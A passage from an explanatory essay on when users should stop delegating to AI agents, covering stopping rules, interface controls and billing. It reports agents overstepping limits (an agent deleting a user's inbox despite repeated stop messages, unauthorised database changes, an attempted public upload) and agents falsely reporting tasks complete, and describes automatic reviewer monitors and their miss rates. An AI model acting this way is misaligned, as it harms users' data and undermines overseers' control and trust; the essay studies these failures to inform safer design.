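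The trials still suggest some easy precautions. A user who wants advice on whether to keep an agent could start a new session with a different model from the one under review. They could give it the test results, the expected costs and the alternatives, without saying who chose the agent or who would be embarrassed if it were dropped. Asking several models to debate the question until they agree seems unwise for now.

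It is also unclear how much such advice would change what managers do. *The Role of AI Agents for De-Escalating Commitment in Digital Innovation Projects* (Marx, Ampel and Lazarine, 2021) proposes a randomised experiment to test whether an AI adviser makes people less likely to persist with a failing project, but it reports no results. Shaw and Nave found that people solving puzzles often accepted a chatbot's wrong answers, so bad advice to continue a project could do real harm.

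### Stopping rules and second decision-makers

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which someone reviews or ends a delegation. It helps because people set the standard before they have a failure to explain away. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had participants fund a product, told them it was doing badly, and let them decide how much more to invest. Some participants had already set a minimum result below which they would change course. Others learned that the researchers would judge how they made the decision instead of how it turned out, or that a bad result would be less of a threat to them. Each approach reduced how much participants put into the failing product.

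A stopping rule works only if people follow it. In an experiment published in 1997 by William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin, managers decided whether to keep a new product on the market after poor early results. Some of the managers who had been given a rule for withdrawing it overrode the rule. Commitment to the product fell when the decision was handed to someone who had not made the original choice. This fits the finding by Staw and colleagues that banks with more turnover among senior managers set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more problem loans.

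Overriding a stopping rule is sometimes right. The vendor may have fixed the fault since the threshold was set, or the agent may have exceeded its cost limit because it was given unusually hard work that month. But the person who chose the agent shouldn't be the one to judge this, because almost any failure can be made to look exceptional. It is better for the rule to trigger a review in which someone else decides whether to make an exception.

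The person who reviews reports on an agent should have the authority to remove its access but no say in the pay or promotion of whoever writes them. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes a survey in which project managers slanted their reports more when the executive receiving them had more power over their careers. In a small company, the reviewer might be the person who manages the computer systems or the accounts.

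An outside reviewer also knows less about the work, and may overreact to a list of errors without having seen any of the successes. The report should therefore list failures alongside the total number of tasks and the cost of the best alternative.

### A monthly report on one agent

Suppose a small software company uses an agent to fix faults in its product. A contractor would charge $70 for each fix, including the time staff would spend checking it. The company's lead developer chose the agent, and the operations manager, who did not, controls its access. In March they agree on three conditions, any of which passes the decision to the operations manager:

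- More than 20% of the tasks that the agent reports as complete fail independent checks.
- The total cost per verified task rises above $70.
- The log shows any action that the agent was not authorised to take.

A verified task is one that passes tests the agent can't edit, followed by a short check by a developer. Staff time includes supervising the agent, checking its work and repairing the damage, at $60 an hour. These are the first three reports:

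| | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent reported complete | 80 | 84 | 90 |
| Tasks verified | 72 | 70 | 63 |
| Share that failed the checks | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Agent's fees | $800 | $900 | $1,150 |
| Staff time | $3,000 | $3,300 | $3,840 |
| Total cost per verified task | $52.78 | $60.00 | $79.21 |
| Unauthorised actions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent was finishing less work each month, and most of the cost was the staff's time. Someone who saw only the agent's own count and the vendor's bill would think it was completing more, at less than $13 a task. A cap on fees would not have caught the problem, because fees were less than a quarter of the total cost.

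June breaches all three conditions. The unauthorised change to the live database needs a response before the end of the month, so the company removes the agent's access to that database on the day the change appears in the log. The cost and the failed checks can wait for the month-end report. The operations manager then has five working days to decide whether to continue, restrict the agent, or replace it. If nobody decides by then, the agent must ask for approval before every action. Without that default, a busy manager could keep the agent running unrestricted by doing nothing.

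Crossing a threshold doesn't mean the company should drop the agent. The operations manager finds that 30 of the 90 tasks involved database changes. Those 30 tasks cost $2,000 and only ten passed the checks, so each verified fix cost $200. The other 60 tasks cost $2,990 and produced 53 verified fixes, at about $56 each. If July's work is similar, the company should give the database work to the contractor and keep the agent for the rest. The report leaves out the total spent since the company adopted the agent, because seeing that sunk cost might tempt someone to defend the original choice.

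The right threshold depends on how many tasks the agent does. If an agent's true failure rate stayed at 10%, it would have less than a 1% chance of failing more than 20% of 80 tasks in a month. With only ten tasks a month, the chance would be about 7%, so the company would hold an unnecessary review roughly once every 14 months. A team with few tasks could combine three months of results or accept the occasional unnecessary review. A threshold of one makes sense for unauthorised actions at any volume, because a single one can reveal a persistent fault in how the company has set up the agent's access.

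Researchers have tested some parts of this arrangement, but not with AI agents. The experiments on product investments support setting minimum results in advance and bringing in a new decision-maker, and the bank study adds some evidence from real decisions. The evidence for independent checks comes from field interviews about IT projects and developers' complaints about false claims of completion. The specific thresholds, the five-day limit and the automatic return to approval prompts are untested. Staff could also make the report look better than it should by giving the agent only easy tasks near the end of a bad month, or by moving its failures into a separate project, as the managers in the state study did with unfinished work.

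People who use an agent alone have nobody to pass the decision to, but they can write down a limit before they start, such as three failed attempts to fix the same fault. When the agent reaches that limit, they could show the results to a friend without saying how much they have spent, and ask what the friend would do next.

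## Interfaces that make withdrawal easier

A monthly report can help a company decide whether to keep an agent, but it is no use to someone who is watching the agent delete files. That person has only the controls on the screen. These are the main designs, compared by what they ask of the user when something goes wrong:

| Design | What the user has to do | Explanation of persistence it addresses |
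|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Read the request and refuse it | Missed warnings |
| Automatic review | Usually nothing | Missed warnings |
| Stop control | Notice the problem and press stop | Vendors make stopping hard |
| Checkpoint with rollback | Notice the damage and restore an earlier version | Reluctance to accept a loss |
| Pause at a time or cost limit | Decide whether to go on | Past investment, ambiguous warnings |
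| Easy restart | Give up the current attempt | Past investment |
| Permissions that narrow after an incident | Decide whether to restore access | Missed warnings, obstacles to stopping |

Continuing to delegate is often the right decision, so a good design also has to let people carry on with little effort. If it interrupts them too often, they may turn it off.

### Stopping an agent from a phone

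In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, saw an AI agent going wrong and immediately tried to stop it, but couldn't. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes orders through messaging apps, on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

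In *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Landymore quotes Yue's screenshots of what happened next. The agent said it would trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its keep list. Yue replied "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". None of these messages stopped it, and she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Fortune reported that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, while the agent's apology mentioned "hundreds of emails".

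Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox but lost her original instruction in the real one. The real inbox was too large for her safeguard, which was only an instruction in the conversation, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent's software condenses the older parts, and an instruction can disappear. Weeks of success on a small inbox were therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle a large one. A permission setting that let the agent read email but not delete it would have worked however long the conversation grew.

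A stop control has to act on the program that runs the agent, because an ordinary message only adds text to the model's input, and the model may not follow it. OpenClaw now lists phrases that cancel a running task, including all three that Yue sent. It added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" in a version dated February 24, about two days after her post (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention her, so the connection is an inference.

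The stop phrase works only if it is the whole message. An agent receives "Stop, those are my real emails!" as an ordinary message, and people in a panic may well write sentences like that. A button avoids this problem. A July 2026 release by OpenClaw kept its stop control usable on different screen sizes.

Even a perfect stop control can't reverse what an agent has already done. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the documentation for another agent, warns that stopping won't undo finished commands or recall a request already sent over the network. How much harm a stop control prevents depends on how fast the agent acts and how soon the user stops it. If an agent deletes two emails a second, a user who stops it from a phone after ten seconds loses 20 emails, while one who takes five minutes to reach the computer loses 600. The damage to PocketOS's database probably happened too quickly for a stop button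 to prevent it.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt lets the user refuse an action before harm happens, but prompts become less effective with repetition. The available figures come mostly from vendors explaining why they are replacing prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Gomes and McPeak give a similar reason for Cursor's change in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They found that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

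A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97. An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran the same commands past its automatic reviewer. The published totals imply these results:

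| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic reviewer caught 89%. Using both would have caught only six more commands than the reviewer alone. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up more of the late-session results.

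The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers guarding their own data may do better. But the testers' miss rate was 86%, so developers could do much better and still have a high miss rate.

It might help if agents asked users fewer and better questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Many of the users who rejected plans probably wanted a different design and saw no danger, but they must have been paying some attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

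What an approval prompt shows may also affect how closely people review an action. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. But developers who inspected diffs, which show a file's changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and propose that prompts preview an action's effects. They present the benefit as a hypothesis, and their survey can't rule out that careful people are just more likely both to inspect diffs and to check commands.

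Other researchers have tried making people think before they rely on AI. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people made decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that users would turn them off if they could. The researchers measured accuracy, trust and preferences, but not withdrawal, and someone who rejects one suggestion may still give the AI the same role later.

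### Automatic review of risky actions

In automatic review, a separate model checks an action before it runs and blocks it if it seems dangerous and the user has not authorised it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced one version in March, and the company made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could sway it. In one case inside Anthropic, the reviewer blocked an agent's attempt to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

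In earlier tests, Anthropic found that its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but read too much into something the user had said. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic says the system should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

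The company also compared real sessions flagged by its safety system. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall.

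Automatic review can prevent harm without prompting users to withdraw, and it may make withdrawal less likely. A blocked agent usually tries another route without involving the user. At Cursor, the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. If an agent attempts something dangerous in 2% of its tasks and the reviewer blocks 85% of those attempts, the user sees harm in only 0.3% of tasks. If the user then gives the same agent access to a system that the reviewer doesn't cover, harm would occur in 2% of tasks, almost seven times the rate the user has seen.

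Showing users how many actions the reviewer has blocked would reduce this problem. Claude Code already does part of this by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the user at least learns that the agent keeps attempting things it shouldn't.

### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint saves a project before the agent changes it, so the user can restore the earlier version. This may help people who would otherwise gamble to avoid a loss. Someone with a ruined database might let the agent try one risky repair after another, which they wouldn't need to do if they could restore yesterday's version.

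Rollback fails when it covers less than the user thinks. It can restore a file but can't unsend an email. A backup doesn't help if the agent can delete it too, as happened at PocketOS. Users also need to know that rollback exists and works, and at first Lemkin didn't.

Rollback may also remove a reason to withdraw, though this is a hypothesis. Part of the effect would be reasonable. After the harmful event, the less experienced shop owner put the chance of further harm at 5.5%, so an agent with live access was worth $330, less than the contractor at $450. If rollback cut the possible loss from $4,000 to $400, the agent would be worth $528 and the owner should keep it. But if rollback sometimes fails and leaves the full loss, keeping the agent is the better choice only if rollback works at least 61% of the time, and an owner who has never tested it could easily misjudge how often it works.

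Some indirect evidence supports the hypothesis. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 34 of 175 answers mentioned limiting or undoing the damage from mistakes. Anthropic lets its agent edit files inside a project without automatic review, partly because users can inspect those edits through version control, which keeps a history of changes. In both cases, being able to check or reverse an action is a reason to allow it with less scrutiny beforehand. To test whether users go too far, researchers would need to give some of them rollback and measure how much access they allow after an error that rollback can't fix.

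### Pauses and restarts

An agent can also pause when a task takes more time or money than expected. The user then has to decide whether to continue, rather than letting the overrun grow gradually. This could help people who keep going because they have already invested a lot or because the warnings are ambiguous. As described earlier, developers who had stepped in over such overruns often wanted this kind of check-in. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checks during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

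Users who want a pause may still not use it well. If the screen shows only a "continue" button, they may press it as automatically as they approve commands. The agent may also report that the job is nearly done, which could be especially persuasive just after an overrun. A better screen would show the original estimate, the current one and the results of independent tests, and the agent would stay paused if nobody answered. The experiments on setting limits in advance support this approach, but they concerned product investments. A cost limit also doesn't stop an agent from causing damage quickly and cheaply.

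Sometimes the user should keep the agent but restart the attempt, discarding the conversation and returning to the last good version of the work. *Sunk Cost*, a guide for programmers who use AI, recommends a new approach after three or four failed attempts, because the AI may keep patching over its own earlier mistakes. This is practical advice without data behind it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of developers said they often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, so many already use this mild form of withdrawal.

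A restart is easier if the user can keep what was useful. A quarter of the developers said they often lost progress after unexpected context resets, in which the agent loses track of the earlier conversation. A good restart tool would save the task description, the tests and a list of what had already failed.

Easy restarts can prolong a hopeless project, however, because each new session looks like a fresh start. Suppose an agent can't do half of all difficult tasks, and each new attempt at the other half has a 50% chance of success. The first attempt at a difficult task then has a 25% chance. After three failures, the agent probably can't do the task, and the fourth attempt has only about a 6% chance. A user who forgets the earlier sessions may still expect 25%. The software should keep counting failed attempts across restarts.

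### Permissions that narrow after an incident

After a serious error, a system could reduce the agent's access without waiting for the user to find the right setting. An agent that mistakenly deletes records from a database might lose permission to change that database but keep its access to everything else.

Leaving withdrawal to users may not be enough. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review, and found no clear sign that these developers used more safeguards to compensate.

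Hedwig, a prototype coding agent, adjusts its own autonomy. It records what a developer approves, rejects and corrects, then scores each proposed action. The score comes from a logistic regression,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a weighted sum of 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has rejected similar actions. Rejections shift the weights so that similar actions score lower. In the demonstration, Hedwig carried out actions scoring above 0.90 silently and listed those between 0.20 and 0.90 in a summary afterwards. It stopped to ask only when the score fell below 0.20. Developers can also set firm prohibitions, or withdraw trust from one kind of change without erasing everything else Hedwig has learned.

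Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They simulated a cautious developer and a permissive one, inventing 20 decisions for each and replaying them three times. Another AI model judged which operations needed a check-in. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written instructions describing each developer's preferences.

| Simulated developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig's check-ins | Claude Code's check-ins |
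|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The test therefore measured how often the software requested input and whether its timing matched another model's judgments. No real users took part, and each condition ran only once. Shukla and colleagues also left out Claude Code's built-in permission prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how often a user of the full product could have refused.

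Hedwig's greatest weakness may be that it learns from approvals. If a developer has approved at least 90% of past actions, it infers that they want fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user meets that threshold, as do people who approve commands without reading them. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which could correct for this, but nobody knows whether it would with real users.

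A fixed rule can restrict an agent without relying on the user to decide after each incident. For example, after any unauthorised change, the agent could lose write access to the affected system until someone restores it. If restoring access takes only one click, users may do it without thinking. A company could require approval from someone who did not choose the agent. A person working alone could set the restriction to last until the next day, when they may be less eager to finish the task. Both versions of the rule work only if the unauthorised change is detected.

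### Which designs have direct evidence

Automatic review has the best direct evidence, from a large experiment and real usage data, but all of it comes from a vendor and concerns harmful actions, not withdrawal. The same experiment is also evidence that ordinary approval prompts often fail. Think-first designs can reduce reliance on wrong advice, but they were tested on decisions about food, not with agents.

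Yue's case shows what can happen without a working stop control, but the rest of the argument for stop controls is inference. The evidence for rollback, pauses and restarts comes from developers' preferences, practical advice and older research on investment decisions. Hedwig shows that software can adjust how often it prompts users, but it doesn't show that people then give agents a more suitable amount of access.

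These gaps matter more for rollback and automatic review than for a reliable stop button. A stop button has little downside and is unlikely to make anyone keep a bad agent. Rollback and automatic review could have that effect by hiding or softening the failures that would otherwise lead people to withdraw, so studies of them especially need to measure what users do with the agent's access afterwards.

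## Billing that gives users a reason to stop

If an agent pauses after three failed attempts, whether the user lets it continue may depend on what a fourth would cost. If each attempt adds $3 to the bill, the user has to decide whether another is worth $3. On a plan with unlimited use, another attempt adds nothing to the bill, so the user may let the agent keep trying all afternoon.

### How vendors charge in late 2026

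Vendors sell agents in four main ways, and many products combine them. A flat subscription costs the same every month, usually with some limit on use. With prepaid credits, the user pays in advance and the agent draws down the balance as it works. Under metered use, the vendor charges for what the agent consumes, most often tokens. Under payment per result, the vendor charges only when the agent achieves what the vendor's terms define as a success. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes subscriptions and payment per token as the main models, and says that several prominent vendors are promoting payment per result.

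GitHub's coding tool, Copilot, used to charge by the request. According to GitHub (2026), a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and the company absorbed much of the difference until it decided it could no longer do so. On June 1 it began charging by the token. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* lists a $10 monthly plan with 1,500 credits, each worth one cent, and a $100 plan with 20,000. Unused credits expire at the end of the month, and users who run out can buy more.

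Replit's paid plans include free agent work up to a limit that resets every five hours, and monthly credits for work beyond it. Replit charges for each request past the limit according to its complexity. Asking the agent for a plan costs money even if it changes no code. Users can also buy packs of credit, and Replit's *Pricing and plans* lists $1,000 of credit for $950.

Intercom's agent, Fin, answers questions from a business's customers. Intercom charges $0.99 for most results and nothing for unsuccessful attempts, according to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Intercom's *Fin pricing* states that businesses using Fin with another company's help desk software pay $49 a month for the first 50 results and lose any they don't use.

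The three products divide the cost of failure differently:

| | Copilot | Replit | Fin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed attempt | The user pays for the tokens | The user pays if the agent finishes the request but gets it wrong | Free, if Intercom counts it as a failure |
| Getting the agent to repair its mistake | The user pays for more tokens | The user pays for another request | Free within the same conversation |

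Replit doesn't refund charges for its agent's work, on the grounds that it has already used the computing power. But its chief executive promised Lemkin a refund after the deletion, so it can make exceptions. None of the three vendors' pricing pages offers compensation for damage an agent does.

Payment per result depends heavily on what counts as a result. If a customer gives up on Fin in frustration and leaves without asking for more help, Intercom counts the question as resolved and charges for it. Intercom drops the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for help. The business using Fin therefore pays for some failures that it is least likely to hear about.

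### Failures that cost more than successes

Under metered billing, a failed attempt often costs more than a successful one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared several coding agents on faults that needed changes in more than one place and found that failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. For one agent, Gemini CLI, failures made up 88% of the total cost. Harder faults probably take more tokens and make agents fail more often, which would explain part of the gap.

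*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) avoids that problem by using a single software task. The median failed run still used about 182,000 input tokens, compared with 82,000 for the median completed run. But the experiment combined five models with seven kinds of supporting software, and the weaker combinations may both waste tokens and fail.

Users also can't tell beforehand what an attempt will cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that when an agent worked on the same problem several times, its most expensive run generally cost twice as much as its cheapest.

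A vendor that charges by the token earns money from these failures, but it may still prefer to prevent them, because customers who keep paying for nothing eventually leave. *Teaming Up with AI* points out that payment per token rewards wordiness, while a subscription rewards the vendor for cutting quality to save money. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows mathematically that vendors who charge by the token can gain by misreporting how many tokens a text contains. It doesn't show that any vendor has done so. The paper proposes charging by the character instead.

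### The price of the next attempt

Suppose a user wants an agent to fix a fault, and the fix is worth $30. The first attempt has a 40% chance of success, and the chance halves after each failure. Each attempt takes $5 worth of the user's time. The table gives the expected gain from each attempt, assuming the earlier ones failed:

| Attempt | Chance of success | Flat plan | $3 per attempt | $3 per attempt, unattended | Flat plan, unattended |
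|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $7.00 | $4.00 | $9.00 | $12.00 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.00 | −$2.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| 3 | 10% | −$2.00 | −$5.00 | $0.00 | $3.00 |
| 4 | 5% | −$3.50 | −$6.50 | −$1.50 | $1.50 |

The user should stop after two attempts on the flat plan and after one at $3 per attempt. Both decisions are correct under the forward-looking rule, so someone who persists longer on a flat plan isn't necessarily influenced by sunk costs.

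If the agent runs unattended and the user's time is valued at zero, the metered charge still gives the user a point at which to stop, because the third attempt only breaks even. The flat plan gives no such point, because every further attempt might succeed and adds nothing to the bill, even though the agent has a 39% chance of never fixing the fault however long it runs.

Those unattended attempts are free only if the agent can't do any harm. If each one carried a 0.1% chance of $4,000 in damage, its expected cost would be $4, and the user on the flat plan should stop after two. The bill wouldn't show that cost, so users have to remember it themselves.

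Under payment per result, the vendor pays for failed attempts, so it has to end the loop. Suppose it charges $12 for a successful fix and spends $2 on computing for each attempt. If its expected revenue is $4.80 from the first attempt, $2.40 from the second and $1.20 from the third, it should stop after two. The user might want it to continue, since a third unattended attempt would produce $3 of expected value for $2 of computing. A vendor that collects only part of the value will therefore sometimes give up too early.

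The price may have no effect on an employee whose company pays, and a higher bill may even help the employee if the company has a token leaderboard. The charge therefore has to reach somebody who cares about it.

### The pull of money already paid

The $30 example leaves out past payments, as the forward-looking rule requires. Past payments might still affect people's decisions, and vendors can change how much by changing when users pay.

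Gourville and Soman (1998) proposed in *Payment Depreciation* that people gradually get used to a past payment, so it influences them less as a sunk cost. They found this in experiments on several kinds of purchase. Wilson Quarterly's *Feel the Pain* describes the same pattern at health clubs, where members who pay once a year exercise a lot in the months after paying and then exercise less, while those who pay monthly go more regularly. The pattern also fits the experiment with theatre season tickets, in which the effect of paying full price faded in the second half of the season.

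If the pattern holds for agents, someone who buys an annual plan will feel the most pressure to keep using the agent in the first few weeks, when they know least about it. They would then find it harder to stop after a serious error in the second week than after the same error in the tenth month. Monthly payments would renew that pressure, but each one would also give the user a chance to reconsider. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and the field experiments covered earlier suggest that past payments often have only a small influence.

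Prepaying could also make the next attempt feel cheaper than it is. In *The Red and the Black* (1998), the behavioural economists Drazen Prelec and George Loewenstein argued that people can enjoy what they have already paid for as if it were free, whereas a running taxi meter spoils the ride. Using prepaid credit today leaves less for next month if the credit carries over, but on the last day before it expires, using it costs nothing. A user with $3 of expiring credit should therefore make the second attempt in the example, even though it would not be worth $3 of new money.

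Expiring credits can produce persistence that looks like a sunk-cost effect but isn't one. An analyst who sees people give an unreliable agent more work at the end of the month needs to know whether those users' credits were about to expire.

Spending is also less likely to restrain users when they barely notice it. Soman (2001), in *Effects of Payment Mechanism on Spending Behavior*, found that past payments strongly reduced people's intention to buy more when the payment method made them write down the amount. Replit lets users turn on automatic reloading, which buys another pack when the balance runs low. This keeps work from being interrupted, but it also removes a moment when the user might have stopped.

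### Budgets and alerts

In 1995 the psychologist Chip Heath proposed that people set a mental budget for a purpose, track their spending against it and become reluctant to continue once they have used it up. His proposal challenged the idea that people generally throw good money after bad. In his experiments, people sometimes refused to invest more even though the next investment would have paid for itself. He expected people to overspend mainly when they had set no budget or the costs were hard to track.

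Both conditions are common with agents. Lemkin had set no budget or alerts when he ran up his first $600 with Replit, and few people can estimate how many tokens an agent is using. A budget can help, but it can also stop good work. Suppose the user in the example has set aside $8 for the fix, and the first metered attempt uses all of it but reveals the cause of the fault. If the next attempt has a 50% chance of success, its expected value is $15, and it costs $8 in fees and time. A user who treats the budget as final would turn down an expected gain of $7.

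An alert lets users decide whether to stop, but it may have unintended effects on prices. American mobile phone companies began warning customers who exceeded their allowances after the federal regulator pressed them over "bill shock", or unexpectedly large bills. Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, used phone bills from 2002 to 2004 to estimate what such alerts would have done. Customers paid little attention to their past usage, so the alerts would have given them new information. But once companies adjusted their prices in response, the average customer would have been $33 a year worse off.

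This is a simulation, and its results depend on whose bills go into it. Jiang (2014) used nationally representative data and found that alerts would leave most consumers worse off but benefit consumers on average, because heavy users would gain a lot. Grubb argues that alerts can help when people underestimate their usage. In competitive markets where people are inattentive but don't underestimate their usage, alerts harm some of them and lower total welfare.

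Agent vendors could respond as the phone companies did. If alerts cut the revenue from surprise charges, a vendor could include fewer credits or charge more for the plan. Careful users who never exceeded their allowance would then pay more for alerts they didn't need.

Spending alerts are also poor warnings of failure. A productive month can trigger one, while an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds uses hardly any tokens. Alerts may also lead users to spend more, since GitHub prompts Copilot users to upgrade as they approach their limits.

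Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, found evidence that alerts can be too weak. They used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw by what mattered to the user and whether the user got it. Of 18 aspects of the agent, consumption and billing had the lowest satisfaction rate, at 35%. One user had paid for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. Another had set an alert at 40,000 tokens and still saw single messages go above 100,000.

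Ma and colleagues also read a sample of the posts closely. Users who had resolved their cost problems had mostly moved their spending somewhere they could predict it, and rarely described a cheaper agent. Repeated failures rarely led people to give up OpenClaw. But people who quit were probably less likely to keep posting about it, so the sample may overrepresent those who stayed.

### Five changes vendors could make

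No published experiment appears to have varied how people pay for an agent and measured whether they stopped delegating to it. The closest is *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), which covers 5,835 runs of coding agents under different spending caps. It randomised whether the software enforced a cap and whether the agent's instructions mentioned it, but no user had to decide whether to continue. The case for each change below therefore rests on inference from prices, older consumer research and users' complaints.

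A hard cap stops spending even if the user hasn't noticed the spending, so it mainly helps when users miss warnings. Ma and colleagues recommend a cap because an alert arrives after the agent has spent the money. The cap has to count every cost. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, says the cap should include failed attempts and stop the run at or just after the limit. It lists background checks and memory functions as costs that are still left out of every task's total.

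Caps can also have side effects when one vendor supplies both the agent and other services. Replit's usage limit blocks every service it bills by use, including hosting, so a user who sets a low limit to control the agent could take their own app offline. The limit also applies only after the user has spent any credit packs. A separate cap for the agent would solve both problems. Vendors that offer caps lose revenue from overruns, but may win customers who would otherwise be afraid to leave an agent running. GitHub (2026) lets company administrators cap each employee's total use and emails the administrators as employees approach the cap, which brings in someone who may have no attachment to the agent.

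A per-task budget is more useful than a monthly cap for deciding when to stop. In the example, a $3 budget forces a decision after the first attempt, while a $60 monthly cap would allow 20. The app-building service Emergent sets a limit on each conversation, and when the agent reaches it, the user can continue, raise the limit or end the session. This addresses past investment and ambiguous warnings, because the user has to decide again before costs grow. But the vendor earns more if users raise the limit, so it has little reason to make stopping the easiest choice.

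Refunds for failed work return the money that might have kept the user from leaving, but they also make the next attempt cheaper. If the user in the example gets the $3 back after every failure, the second attempt has an expected charge of 60 cents and becomes worth making, at a gain of 40 cents. With an unattended agent, the user would again have no point at which to stop. A vendor that offers refunds should therefore also limit the number of attempts, which it would want to do anyway once it was paying for them. A cash refund would leave the user free to go elsewhere, whereas credits can be spent only with the same vendor.

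Refunding failed work could be very expensive for a vendor that charges by usage. If half of all attempts fail and a failure uses twice as many tokens as a success, two-thirds of the vendor's revenue comes from failed work. If it refunded that work, it would have to triple the price of successful work to earn the same amount. Refunds would give it a reason to make the agent fail less, but also a reason to dispute what counts as failure. Intercom could choose payment per result partly because its older model of charging per account was under threat. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, O'Reilly of Intercom explains that if Fin did its job, a client with 1,000 customer service staff might eventually need only 200 accounts.

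When credits expire, users can reasonably give an agent extra work to avoid losing them. Credits that don't expire would remove that reason. They may do little to help people leave, though, because users who leave would still lose their remaining balance. Refundable credits would fix that. Vendors have a reason to resist both changes, because they keep the money from unused credits without supplying any computing. Replit's packs expire after six months. The $50 discount on the largest pack is worth taking only if the buyer sees less than a 10% chance of leaving with half of it unused and unrefunded.

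Letting users leave without penalty would address the ways vendors make stopping hard. Copilot users can cancel at any time, but the cancellation takes effect only at the end of the billing cycle. Replit warns that it may lock the accounts of customers who dispute a charge through their bank, which is a serious threat to anyone whose app runs there. A better policy would keep the app and its data available until the dispute is settled.

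Vendors may lose less revenue than they fear by making cancellation easy, because people often don't get round to cancelling. At health clubs, members who paid extra for a monthly contract they could cancel were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members on annual contracts. Users may therefore need a set date for deciding whether to continue, as well as the right to cancel.
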